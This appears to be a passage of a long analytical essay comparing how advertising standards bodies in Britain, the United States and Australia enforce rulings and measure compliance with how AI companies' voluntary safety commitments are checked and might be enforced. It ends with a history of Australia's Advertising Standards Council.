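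*Adverse publicity* depends on journalists and customers taking an interest. The British Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) publishes its rulings on Wednesdays, and Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Received an adverse ASA decision* suggests that bigger news that morning can crowd them out. Coverage therefore varies a lot from week to week, and a company can't easily estimate its loss. The ASA has tried to make the loss more predictable. It writes its web pages about non-compliant companies so that they appear when a customer searches for the company's name, and it can buy search advertisements that draw attention to the breach. In January 2022 it bought advertisements on Instagram naming influencers who had repeatedly failed to label paid posts.

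*Compulsory checking before publication* is meant for advertisers who want bad publicity. If the Authority finds a poster seriously offensive and suspects the company was seeking complaints, the poster owners can insist that the Committee's advice staff check all the company's posters, usually for two years. The advice staff and the poster owners both have to cooperate, because checking achieves nothing if a poster owner will put up an unchecked design. French Connection, a clothing chain, received this penalty in 2001 after complaints about posters that played on its initials, FCUK.

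*Removal of paid search advertisements* is up to the search engine. The Authority can ask Google, for example, to take down an advertisement that breaks the code or links to a page that does. RPC's *ASA rules against brand for an ad it had never seen* describes a ruling against Golden Vape, an e-cigarette seller that told the Authority it had never advertised on Google. It had listed a product on eBay, and a third-party site, Shoparade.uk, had automatically turned the listing into a search advertisement. The Authority still held Golden Vape responsible. But the seller said it had no control over the advertisement, and Shoparade never answered the Authority's enquiries, so Google was the obvious party to ask to remove it.

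*Referral to a public authority* comes last. In Britain, trading standards officers first ask the company for a formal undertaking to stop. If it refuses or breaks the undertaking, they can seek an injunction, and a company that defies the injunction is in contempt of court. The ASA's *Codes and rulings* includes a public list of the companies it has referred, so referral brings further publicity. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority, the national consumer agency, has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first, which for a large advertiser is far more than the cost of withdrawing a campaign.

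### What the Federal Trade Commission does with referrals

The American system relies less on publishers and more on the National Advertising Division's referrals, most of which go to the Federal Trade Commission.

Mary Engle, then the Commission's associate director for advertising practices, accounted in 2016 for the 50 files it had received between January 2011 and August 2016. Kelley Drye's *FTC Associate Director for Advertising Practices Elucidates the Commission’s Handling of Referrals* gives her figures as percentages, which are converted to cases here. In 11 cases the company went back to the Division at the Commission's suggestion. Staff settled another 10 without an investigation. In 11 more they took no action or the outcome was unclear. They opened formal investigations in four cases and later closed all four, and one case led to law enforcement action. Most of the others were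 still under review or overlapped with existing investigations and lawsuits. Engle also said that her office's chief of staff handled most referrals alone, according to LexBlog.

A staff attorney at the Division later counted the closed cases in BBB National Programs' *FTC Stats On NAD Referrals* (2019), published by the non-profit that runs the Division:

| Outcome of closed referrals | 2015–16 | 2017–18 |
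|---|---|---|
| Company returned to the Division | 9 | 4 |
| Company changed or dropped its advertising | 5 | 9 |
| Commission investigated, then took no further action | 1 | 2 |
| Commission took no action | 4 | 4 |

The attorney concludes that the Commission resolved 15 of 19 cases in each period. Those totals include the three cases that it investigated and then left alone. Not counting those three as resolved, the company returned or changed its advertising in 27 of 38 cases, or about 70%. The count leaves out open cases and those outside the Commission's jurisdiction, and it was meant to persuade advertisers to take part.

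Even the lower figure is surprisingly good, given how rarely the Commission punishes anyone. In one case that did end in a penalty, Coorga Nutraceuticals, which sold a supplement that supposedly reversed grey hair, agreed with its co-defendants to pay $391,335, almost three years after the referral. A one-in-fifty chance of a payment that size is an expected loss of under $8,000, which wouldn't persuade a company to drop a claim that earns more than that.

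Companies probably fear the investigation more than the fine. An investigation brings legal bills and demands for documents, and officials may ask about claims the Division never reviewed. *What Happens When NAD Refers a Matter to the FTC*, by Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm that handles these cases, says that hearing from the Commission is usually enough to send an advertiser back to the Division. The Coldest Water, which sells insulated bottles, returned within about a month. Conair took two months to stop calling its Cuisinart range "The Most Trusted Name in the Kitchen".

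Other companies have waited and lost little. In February 2020 the Division referred ConsumerTrack to the Commission over advertisements for a "free" credit score that allegedly hid a subscription. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's April Closing Letters* reports that by early April the Commission had decided not to act, citing its resources and priorities among other reasons. A dispute over Implus's shoe insoles took a year and a half to resolve, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *NAD Referral to FTC Ends with Discontinuance of Claims*. Implus did drop the claims, but an advertising campaign is often over in less than a year and a half.

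About two thirds of the companies the Division referred in 2017 and 2018 had never taken part in one of its cases before. This fits the idea that regular users comply because they want the Division available for their own complaints against rivals. T-Mobile is a recent exception. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations* describes a case in which the appeal panel found that the company had made no genuine attempt to correct a price comparison, and initially decided to refer the company. T-Mobile then said it would ask the Division to reopen the case with new evidence, which brought it back into the process but probably also gave it more time.

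In December 2025 T-Mobile refused to take part in a case that AT&T had brought over network capacity. It said it still supported the system but was refusing because AT&T was suing the Division's parent organisation. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) announced that the file would also go to state attorneys general and to online platforms with which the Division has a reporting relationship. The claims had appeared on YouTube, Facebook and T-Mobile's own website, so the platforms could act on the first two.

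### Advertising that needs no publisher

Media refusal doesn't work in space that the advertiser controls, such as the shampoo company's banner, a shop sign or a company website, so *s* is zero there. Deloitte found that the few Australian advertisers who defied rulings were mostly small or medium-sized businesses with signs on their own premises. One advertiser accounted for 19 of the 21 refusals to comply in 2014. Deloitte didn't name it, but it was almost certainly Wicked Campers, which rented out vans painted with crude slogans.

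The company's ads were on its own vans, so no publisher could refuse to run them. But the vans needed registration, which the company didn't control, so Queensland passed a law allowing the state to cancel the registration of a vehicle whose owner ignores a ruling by the advertising board. The law didn't cover vans registered in other states, some of which later passed similar laws.

Websites are harder to deal with because a company can run one without anyone approving its contents. The British Authority can only make the site harder to find or warn people looking for it. Social media falls in between, because a company writes its own posts but the platform can delete them and also sells the paid advertisements around them.

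A newspaper's advertising department might handle a few hundred advertisements a week, few enough for somebody to read. Online platforms use automated systems to sell space to anyone with an account, and CAP notes that the number of advertisements at any one time may run into billions. British advertisers spent over £14 billion on search and nearly £13 billion on online display in 2023. The Authority has responded by looking for breaches itself instead of waiting for complaints. Its monitoring software processed about three million advertisements in 2023, and staff review those it flags.

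CAP's procedures usually give a company five working days to change an advertisement, or 24 hours if it has already lost a full investigation. After that, the Committee can send a take-down notice to the platform. Amazon, Google, Meta, TikTok and Yahoo have volunteered to act on such notices, but only for breaches that leave no reasonable room for another interpretation. According to the law firm CMS, the Authority and the Committee had a total of nearly 34,000 advertisements changed or withdrawn in 2024.

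A few platforms now reach so much of the audience that their refusal to run an advertisement could hurt an advertiser more than a newspaper's ever did. But their cooperation is voluntary, they earn money from the advertisements, and they usually act after people have seen them. A seller who loses one account can often open another. In the invented example, *s* might be 90% or 15% depending on how quickly two or three companies respond.

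### Who could refuse an AI company

A frontier AI company would need a strong reason to obey an industry ruling, because withdrawing a model costs far more than withdrawing a poster. The sanction would therefore have to cut off much of the company's business, or stop the model whether or not the company agreed. Several kinds of business could impose part of such a sanction.

*Cloud providers* come closest to the publisher's role. A developer that rents its computing power can't serve a model if its provider refuses to host it. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, over posts that encouraged violence, and Parler was offline for about a month. But Google, Meta and xAI run their own data centres, so they are like an advertiser with its own website. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they would lose money as shareholders,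 as well as sales, if they refused to serve those developers. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are public, and nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

*App stores* could act just as fast. Apple and Google removed Parler's app within days of the attack on the Capitol. Removal would hurt a company that depends on phone users, but people can also use a chatbot in a browser, and businesses mostly connect to models directly. Google would also be judging its competitors' products.

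*Large customers* could demand compliance in their contracts, as the payment card companies do with shops. Visa, Mastercard and others founded a council that writes security standards, and they enforce the standards through the banks that process card payments. A shop that ignores them risks penalties and eventually losing the ability to take cards. Banks and hospitals could similarly refuse any model whose developer had failed an independent audit. They would have to act together to have much effect, though, and a bank that refused the best model on its own would mostly put itself at a disadvantage.

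*Insurers* could refuse cover or charge more for it. This matters only to developers that want insurance, but legal claims are giving them more reason to want it. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that OpenAI faces a class action over an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Thomas gives reasons to expect little from insurers on the most severe risks. The pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and the government provides more on top of that. A developer may also discount the risk of a catastrophe because the damages would far exceed what it could pay. Cyber insurers eventually improved their customers' security, but mainly by insisting on basics such as prompt software updates. An insurer could probably make a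 careless developer adopt ordinary precautions, but it is less likely to know whether a new model can help design a pathogen.

A related idea is to offer companies legal protection that they can lose. Thomas describes SB-813, a California bill under which licensed private organisations would verify AI companies, and those that passed would get some benefits in liability cases. The prospect of losing this protection would add to a company's expected loss from breaking the rules. Joining would be voluntary, so a company that thought the protection was worth less than the cost of following the rules would stay out.

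*Government buyers* have the clearest authority to set conditions. American agencies already require cloud services to pass a security review, known as FedRAMP, before using them. They could also require a developer to follow its own safety framework or an industry standard. But agencies need the best models, so losing access to a developer's models would hurt the government too, and a developer with enough private customers could do without government contracts.

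No AI safety body has publicly arranged for any of these businesses to act against a company that ignores a ruling. The Frontier Model Forum includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three largest cloud companies, but it issues no rulings for them to enforce. Nvidia, whose chips most developers need, signed the September accord with the White House, but none of the accord's four points calls for suppliers to turn away a company that breaks its commitments. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no announced penalties, and a model's audit certificate would have little effect unless a cloud provider or buyer required it.

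The AI industry also lacks a system for referring companies that ignore rulings to a regulator. At the White House, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, and Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission has long brought cases against companies that broke their privacy promises, on the ground that this deceives customers, and it could in principle treat broken safety promises the same way. An industry body could start investigating such promises and sending its files to the Commission, as the National Advertising Division does, without any new law.

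Copying media refusal would take more preparation. Cloud companies and large buyers would write the authority's standards into their contracts before there was any particular company to refuse, as British publishers did with the advertising code. If a cloud company first invoked a safety rule against a competitor's model during a dispute, it would appear to be using the rule to win customers, and a court might agree.

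## How often companies keep to industry rules

Advertising standards bodies report that nearly every company they rule against complies, even though most of these bodies can't fine anyone. Researchers who collect advertisements and check them against industry codes find much more rule-breaking. Both can be right, because a company can obey every ruling it receives and still regularly break the code in advertisements that nobody complains about. AI companies have no rulings to obey yet, so researchers have instead tried to check whether the companies keep their public promises.

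### What a 97% compliance rate counts

The British rates in the table come from two yearly lists of targets, the ASA's *2024 Objectives KPIs* and *Performance against our 2025 objectives*. Ad Standards gave the first Australian rate to the national competition regulator in 2018, and its latest full review, *Review of Operations 2024* (2025), has no newer one. The second Australian rate is for the ABAC Scheme, which judges alcohol marketing, and comes from Brews News' *ABAC 2025 Annual Report Released*. The American rate is second-hand, a "reported" figure in the law firm Olshan's *NAD Expands Its Referral Processes to Include Attorneys General*.

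| Body | Published rate | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising Standards Authority, Britain | 92% in 2024, 96% in 2025 | Formal investigations "enforced" |
| Ad Standards, Australia | 97% in 2018 | Decisions of its complaints panel |
| ABAC Scheme, Australia | 100% for 27 years | Panel decisions, signatory companies only |
| National Advertising Division, United States | 97%, undated | Decisions of the Division |

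All four rates measure what happens after a ruling, not the share of advertisements that follow the code. Suppose companies run 10,000 advertisements and 1,000 break the code. People complain about 50 of the 1,000, the standards body upholds every complaint, and companies withdraw 48. The body can truthfully report 96% compliance, but the share of advertisements that follow the code has risen only from 90% to 90.4%.

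Rulings can change the behaviour of companies that nobody complained about. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority ruled against several airlines over environmental claims and later checked the rest of the industry. According to Gordons' *ASA and CAP have Published their Annual Report* (2025), only five of the 140,000 advertisements it monitored in April 2024 broke the rules. That is a very good result, though how good depends on how many of the advertisements made environmental claims, since one that gives only a fare can't break a rule about them.

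The ABAC Scheme's compliance rate may reveal little about how often advertisements follow its code, because it measures whether companies obey the panel's orders. The panel made 103 decisions in 2025 and ordered advertisements or packaging off the market in 52 of them. Companies that had signed up to the code obeyed every time, so the scheme reports 100% compliance even though about half the marketing it judged broke the code. The scheme also checks marketing before publication if a company asks. It rejected or changed 282 of the 2,766 items it checked, about one in ten, even though these came from companies careful enough to ask.

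### How companies come to count as obedient

Under the American procedure, a company can be counted as complying once it promises to comply. BBB National Programs explains that the National Advertising Division closes a case when the advertiser agrees to make the recommended changes. If the advertiser doesn't make them, someone, usually the rival that brought the case, has to notice and return to the Division. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 143 closed cases, 24 of which were follow-ups about whether a company had kept to an earlier decision.

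Twelve of the 143 cases carry a code that evidently means referral to a government agency, since T-Mobile's refusal in December 2025 is among them. Four were follow-ups, and in the other eight the company had refused to take part or to accept the decision. The compliance rate is 97% if only the four follow-ups count as disobedience, and 92% if all twelve cases do.

The National Advertising Division referred an average of twelve cases a year to the authorities from 2013 to 2020 and five a year from 2021 to 2024, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025), which calls the lower number a positive sign. The Division referred five cases in 2023, nine in 2024 and, if the code means what it appears to, twelve in 2025. By its own measure, companies have recently become a little less willing to cooperate.

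In Australia, a ruling against an advertisement can count as a success even if the advertiser does nothing. Mumbrella's *Ad Standards rulings ignored as brands fall short on accountability* followed four social media advertisements that the Ad Standards panel had ruled against. Only Amazon replied, saying its advertisement had already stopped running. Panel House, a car parts shop, ignored the rulings against two videos, one of which made fun of people with Down syndrome, until TikTok took both down. An alcohol brand didn't reply either, and Ad Standards referred its post to Meta. The director of Ad Standards pointed out that the advertiser or the platform had changed or removed three of the four. The public benefited, but none of the three shows an advertiser changing its behaviour because the panel told it to.

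The compliance rate also depends on whether it counts all of a panel's decisions or only those that found a breach. The Australian panel assessed 299 advertisements in 2024 and found 88 in breach. If nine companies had defied it, compliance would have been 97% of all its decisions but only 90% of those that required a company to act. Ad Standards probably meant the stricter measure in 2018, but its wording could mean either. Its newest statement is vaguer. AdNews' *Ad Standards complaints jump 26%* reports that the panel found 91 of 254 advertisements in breach in 2025, and that the director said the "vast majority" of advertisers comply.

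### What samples of advertisements show

Measuring how many advertisements follow a code requires collecting them without waiting for complaints, as the British Authority's monitoring software does. ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* describes a study of alcohol advertising in which the software gathered nearly 6,000 paid online advertisements from early 2025 and compared them with all the alcohol rules. About 96% appeared to comply. The Authority's enforcement rate for that year matches this figure only by coincidence. The study probably overestimates compliance, because any breach the software missed counted as compliance. Among advertisements for alcohol-free drinks, 48% had possible problems, often because they didn't state the alcohol content clearly.

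The Authority's study of influencers, published in May 2025, is less flattering and therefore more convincing. It collected 50,000 pieces of content from 390 influencers on Instagram and TikTok, and staff checked a sample of the likely advertisements. About 57% had a proper label, 9% had an unclear one and 34% had none. In 2021 the share with a proper label was 35%, although that earlier study covered only Instagram. The labelling rule is very simple, but more than a third of the posts still broke it after years of guidance and public naming.

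Independent researchers have mostly studied alcohol and food advertising. *An Empirical Evaluation of the US Beer Institute's Self-Regulation Code Governing the Content of Beer Advertising* (Babor, Xuan and colleagues, 2013) covers all 289 beer advertisements shown nationally during the American college basketball tournament from 1999 to 2008. Fifteen public health professionals rated each advertisement against the brewers' own code. Between 35% and 74% broke it, depending on the version of the code and the scoring method. The most common breaches were linking beer with social success and using content that appeals to people under 21.

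*Do UK Television Alcohol Advertisements Abide by the Code of Broadcast Advertising Rules Regarding the Portrayal of Alcohol?* (Searle, Alston and French, 2014) reports a survey of 373 members of the public about seven alcohol advertisements recently shown on British television. Each person watched one advertisement and responded to 40 statements drawn from the code. Three quarters of them gave at least one answer that implied a breach, and the share ranged from 49% to 91% depending on the advertisement.

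This method is very sensitive. If all 40 statements could point to a breach, a viewer who misjudged each of them 3.4% of the time would have a 75% chance of reporting at least one breach by mistake. The result shows that ordinary viewers often take from an advertisement a message that the code forbids, which the Authority's software is not designed to detect, but it doesn't show that three quarters of alcohol advertisements break the code.

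In a study of food advertising, Roberts, Pettigrew and colleagues (2012) recorded two months of children's television in five Australian cities in late 2010. *Compliance with Children's Television Food Advertising Regulations in Australia* counts 951 breaches, 332 of the industry's voluntary codes and 619 of the compulsory broadcasting standards. Companies did not obviously keep to the compulsory standards better, but those standards applied to every advertiser, while the codes covered only companies that had signed them. These counts can't be turned into a rate like the beer study's.

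Reported compliance seems to depend a good deal on who does the checking. Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein (2013) reviewed research from many countries in *The Impact of Initiatives to Limit the Advertising of Food and Beverage Products to Children*. Peer-reviewed papers found that children still saw a great deal of advertising for unhealthy food, while industry-sponsored reports found that companies adhered closely to their codes. Some of the industry reports were probably right about compliance, since a company can keep a pledge that permits most of what it was already doing. Public health researchers have leanings too, and a rater who thinks beer advertising is harmful may be more likely than a brewer to judge that an advert breaks the code.

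Compliance rates are most credible when the rule requires little judgement. Two people will nearly always agree on whether a post carries the word "Ad", but they may well disagree on whether a commercial links beer with social success. Most AI commitments are closer to the second kind of rule.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-made images and sound. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

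The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 judgements in all, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The two scorers agreed 75.6% of the time. If each answered yes about half the time, they would have agreed on half the items by chance, so they achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Wang and colleagues blame vague wording for much of the disagreement. It is unclear, for example, exactly what a company must do to show that it is "advancing privacy".

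The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where eleven got zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because three companies scored two thirds and the remaining two can't have scored more than one third each. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

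Labelling AI-made content scored highest, at 92%, but many companies got full marks because they made no audio or images to label. The eight that did averaged 84%.

A zero on this scale means only that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it. Scores could also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undercut it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The 53% therefore measures documented effort, and the true rate of promise-keeping could be higher or lower.

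The result most relevant to AI safety bodies is that the Frontier Model Forum's six members took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The scoring favours members slightly, because companies earned the point for sharing information about risks largely by belonging to the Forum. But that is one indicator in thirty, worth about three percentage points, and the gap is more than 30. A likelier explanation is that the members are the companies that build the most advanced models, have the largest safety teams and publish the most about them. All six also signed in the first round, in July 2023. The study can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show that joining the Forum made any company behave better.

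### The Seoul promises and the grades of 2026

One of the promises that companies made in Seoul, which anyone can check, was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty (60%) had published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). None of the three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, had done so.

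*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also counts at least twelve companies, but includes those that had only announced a framework. More than half of the twelve had done so in 2025, which suggests that the Paris deadline prompted some of them to act.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores were low, which the researchers thought natural for such a young field. Their more serious complaint was that the commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. By contrast, the shampoo company in the first section could be asked for its clinical trial because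 its poster had made a definite claim.

The most important Seoul promise, and the hardest to check, is that a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below limits the company set itself. Outsiders would learn that a company had reached this point only if the company announced it or an employee disclosed it.

The newest broad comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies in six areas, and the July edition covers nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. xAI, DeepSeek and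 Mistral failed.

The grades for single areas are more informative than the totals. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, the highest grade in any area is a B+, for sharing information. The panel was least satisfied with "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people. No company scored above a D+ in that area, and six of the nine failed.

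The panel's school-style grades reflect how good a company's practices are, whether or not the company promised them, so they are not compliance rates. A firm that made few promises and kept them all could still fail. Rankings are misleading too, because a company's place depends partly on how its competitors do. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but one of those two places came from xAI's fall from fourth to seventh.

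### Why outsiders see so little of what AI companies do

Anyone who sees a poster that breaks the advertising code can photograph it and complain, and the photograph is most of the evidence. AI safety tests take place inside the company, and if staff cut one short to meet a launch date, the released model looks the same to its users, at least until something goes wrong.

Outsiders can check some AI commitments more easily than others. They can quickly find out whether a company has a framework, and anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request or an image generator labels its pictures. The public can learn about a company's pre-release tests only from its own reports and the outsiders it invites. Weight security is the hardest to check, and publishing too much detail about it would help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one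 company had disclosed something on each of their security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

Advertising regulators have begun to face a milder version of the problem, since two people looking at the same website may now see different advertisements. A legal gambling advertisement can still break the code if the system shows it to a child. To detect this, the British Authority uses software profiles that imitate children browsing the web. Gordons reports that 133 of 82,657 recorded advertising displays were age-restricted advertisements shown to a child profile or to one with no stated age. Google and Meta have also promised the Authority better access to their advertising archives over several years. It needs the platforms' help because it can't check targeting by looking at the advertisements alone.

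Outside reviewers' access to AI companies in 2026 depends on similar goodwill. OpenAI got the best marks for risk assessment in the July index partly because it chose to work with a range of outside testers. The US government's testing also began with voluntary agreements, under which OpenAI and Anthropic let the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine their models directly. Other reviewers depend on questionnaires. Five companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Survey answers are better than nothing, but they are still the company's account of itself. The auditors that six companies promised to hire under the September accord should see more, although they will report to the companies'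 own boards.

A tester with access only to a model can find that it will help someone write malicious code. The tester would need internal records to learn whether the company ran the tests in its framework, who decided that the results were acceptable, or how many employees could copy the weights.

The British Authority deals with hidden evidence by treating a company's silence as a breach. Wang and colleagues scored silence in much the same way, but they had no power to demand documents, so a company that kept its commitments without publicising it got the same zero as one that ignored them. They recommend that companies publish an account of what they did about each part of a commitment, perhaps six months after making it.

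### Which figures can be set side by side

The British Authority's 96% and the White House study's 53% measure different things, so they don't show that advertisers are nearly twice as reliable as AI companies. The 96% covers companies that already had a ruling against them, backed by publishers and trading standards officers. The 53% comes from checking AI companies, none of which had a ruling against them, on promises that carried no sanction. There is no figure for the AI industry equivalent to the 96%.

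The most comparable figures are 57% from the influencer study and 60% for the Seoul frameworks, because both measure whether somebody did one definite thing in public. The comparison is fair but limited. It reflects poorly on the AI companies, because they had made their promise to governments, while the influencers were mostly individuals with no legal department. The AI figure also covers only twenty companies, each of which was supposed to publish one document, so a single company changes it by five percentage points.

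The beer study and the White House study both asked experts to apply loosely worded rules, so both totals would change if the experts read the rules differently. Comparisons between companies within such a study are more reliable than the totals, because the same reading applies to every company. OpenAI very probably had better-documented practices than Apple in 2024, whatever the true average was.

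Advertising's clearest advantage is that compliance can be compared over time. The Authority checked influencers in 2021 and again in 2025 against essentially the same rule, so it can say that labelling improved. Nobody can do this for most AI commitments yet, partly because the companies write the rules and can alter them. Reviewers for the July index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Unlike an advertiser, which can't delete rules from the advertising code, an AI company can delete a promise and still have a clean record when measured against its current framework.

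If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI starts to judge companies, it will be able to publish a compliance rate like Britain's 96%. With perhaps a dozen companies and a few rulings a year, that rate could easily be 100%, and readers would learn very little from it. The authority could get a more useful figure by picking, at random and without warning, some of the safety tests that each company's framework requires and asking for the records.

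## Why Australia's first advertising standards body closed in 1996

Newspapers, radio stations and television channels had promised to enforce the rulings of Australia's Advertising Standards Council, a sanction that no AI safety body has. The council heard complaints for almost 23 years. It closed at the end of 1996, five months after a tribunal ended a separate agreement about how media owners dealt with advertising agencies.

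### The accreditation scheme

An advertising agency usually books space for a client and pays the newspaper or station later. If the agency goes bankrupt before paying, the media owner may lose the money, so Australian media owners checked agencies' finances before giving them credit, a process called accreditation. Six organisations ran these checks separately until January 1968, when press, radio and television associations formed the Media Council of Australia. The Press' *News Organisation In Australia* (1968) reported that the council, chaired by Rupert Murdoch, would start by streamlining accreditation.

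An accredited agency could buy space on about two months' credit and earned a commission from the media owner. The Media Council capped this commission at 10% for commercial television and big-city newspapers. *Irk, eeek, oh! & really?* (2015) gives the fullest account, but its publisher, the Advertising Standards Bureau, succeeded the Advertising Standards Council and has an interest in how the events are portrayed.

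Media owners liked the cap because they no longer had to outbid one another for an agency's business. Accredited agencies liked having credit that a newcomer might not get. Advertisers had less reason to like the scheme. Robert Koltai, a lawyer at Colgate-Palmolive who later led the campaign against it, recalled that only accredited agencies could buy space, so even a very large company could not buy directly and bargain for a discount. He added that television paid the highest commission, which gave agencies a reason to recommend it.

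### A complaints body as a public benefit

The Trade Practices Act 1974 put the scheme in legal doubt because rival media owners had agreed on common terms for agencies. The Act's rules on restrictive practices covered agreements in restraint of trade and exclusive dealing (Federal Register of Legislation, *Trade Practices Act 1974*, 1974). But companies could apply for authorisation, a regulator's permission for an agreement that competition law might otherwise forbid.

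*Exemptions, Notifications and Authorisations* (Bhojani, 1996) explains the procedure from the point of view of a commissioner at the regulator. The companies have to persuade the regulator that the public benefit outweighs the harm from reduced competition. The regulator publishes a draft decision and holds a conference if an interested party asks for one. Permission covers only future conduct. Anyone dissatisfied can go to a tribunal, which hears the whole matter from the beginning.

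An agreement that protects media owners from bad debts is hard to justify under this test, because the benefit is mostly private. A complaints service open to every reader and viewer is much easier to justify. The Advertising Standards Council first met in February 1974, six months before the Act became law, and media owners made it central to their case for accreditation.

Historians and participants disagree about how far that was the reason for founding the Council. In *Advertising Standards Board*, the historian Crawford describes it as a response to a perceived rise in consumer dissatisfaction. Koltai thought media owners created it to provide "some semblance" of a public benefit, and compared its arrival to the birth of Rosemary's baby. The Advertising Standards Bureau largely agrees with Koltai about the motive, and the dates are consistent with that view. But Parliament put consumer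 protection into the same Act, so media owners were probably responding to both unhappy consumers and the new law.

The Council did real work. Its first chairman, the former judge Sir Richard Kirby, sat with five public members and five from the industry. In 1975 they upheld a complaint about an imitation suede jacket and dismissed one about the price of opera tickets. In 1980 they found that cigarette advertisements starring the comedian Paul Hogan broke a rule against appealing to children. The head of the agencies' federation responded that self-regulation was "under fire", and consumer groups complained that the case had taken about 18 months.

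### The rulings of 1976 to 1988

The regulator, then called the Trade Practices Commission, authorised the accreditation scheme in 1976 but attached conditions. The newspaper company Herald and Weekly Times and other applicants appealed, and in 1978 the Trade Practices Tribunal approved the scheme on conditions the applicants could accept. The Tribunal counted the benefits of the advertising codes as benefits of accreditation. This was reasonable at the time because the same media owners ran both, and the committee that accredited agencies also looked after the main advertising code, at least at first.

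Consumer groups then learned to use the authorisation procedure. In 1983 the Council added two public members after comments from the Commission's chairman. The Australian Consumers' Association opposed a further authorisation in 1985, lost in 1986 and appealed. The Tribunal refused authorisation in 1987 but let the Media Council revise the scheme and try again. Its president, Justice Lockhart, held that the Tribunal could consider how the codes worked in practice as well as their text. The Media Council accepted more public members, a stronger public majority in the quorum, a bigger public role in revising the codes, and a committee to choose public members for the code committees. The Tribunal approved the revised scheme in 1988.

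The Consumers' Association had asked for changes like these for years without success, and got them when media owners needed permission for something they wanted.

By 1988 the codes had their own authorisation, ten years newer than the one for accreditation. They needed it because competing publishers who agree to refuse an advertiser may be engaging in an illegal boycott, and in 1987 the Tribunal had treated one of the applications on that basis. The Commission had examined several self-regulatory schemes for such effects, according to *Advertising self-regulation under scrutiny in Australia*. Because the two authorisations were separate, a regulator could withdraw one and leave the other in place.

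### Why the regulator separated complaints from accreditation

In 1995 the Commission reviewed accreditation and revoked the permission, which it could do after a "material change of circumstances". It found several such changes. Agencies had grown, their finances had changed, more of them worked without accreditation, and specialist firms now bought media space for advertisers. The Commission also found that the codes and complaints system ran separately from accreditation, and saw no reason to think that one still depended on the other.

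This last finding removed most of the public benefit. Under the test, the Tribunal compares what is likely to happen with the agreement and without it. If complaints handling will continue either way, it can't count in the agreement's favour. The Tribunal had to weigh the remaining benefits of accreditation, such as safer credit, against an agreed limit on commissions and a barrier to new agencies.

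A later case about taxis illustrates the reasoning. From 1986 the Commission let taxi networks penalise drivers who refused approved payment cards. Twenty years later most drivers took cards anyway, because they would lose too many fares otherwise. In *Application by Michael Jools* (2006), the Australian Competition Tribunal applied the test from the accreditation case and set the permissions aside. Bhojani's 1997 speech, *"Public Benefits" under the Trade Practices Act*, described the general rule as requiring a "nexus", or connection, between the claimed benefit and the restriction.

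The Media Council and the agencies' federation appealed and lost. The Federal Court of Australia lists the decision under 26 July 1996.

Unaccredited agencies were by then a substantial part of the industry, which suggests that the scheme was never quite as comprehensive as Koltai remembered. Quester (1996) surveyed both groups shortly before the Commission's decision, in *A study of accredited and unaccredited Australian advertising agencies*. The two groups differed significantly in size and make-up but shared some attitudes about marketing. If many agencies could manage without accreditation, it was also worth less to those that had it.

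### The advertisers' campaign

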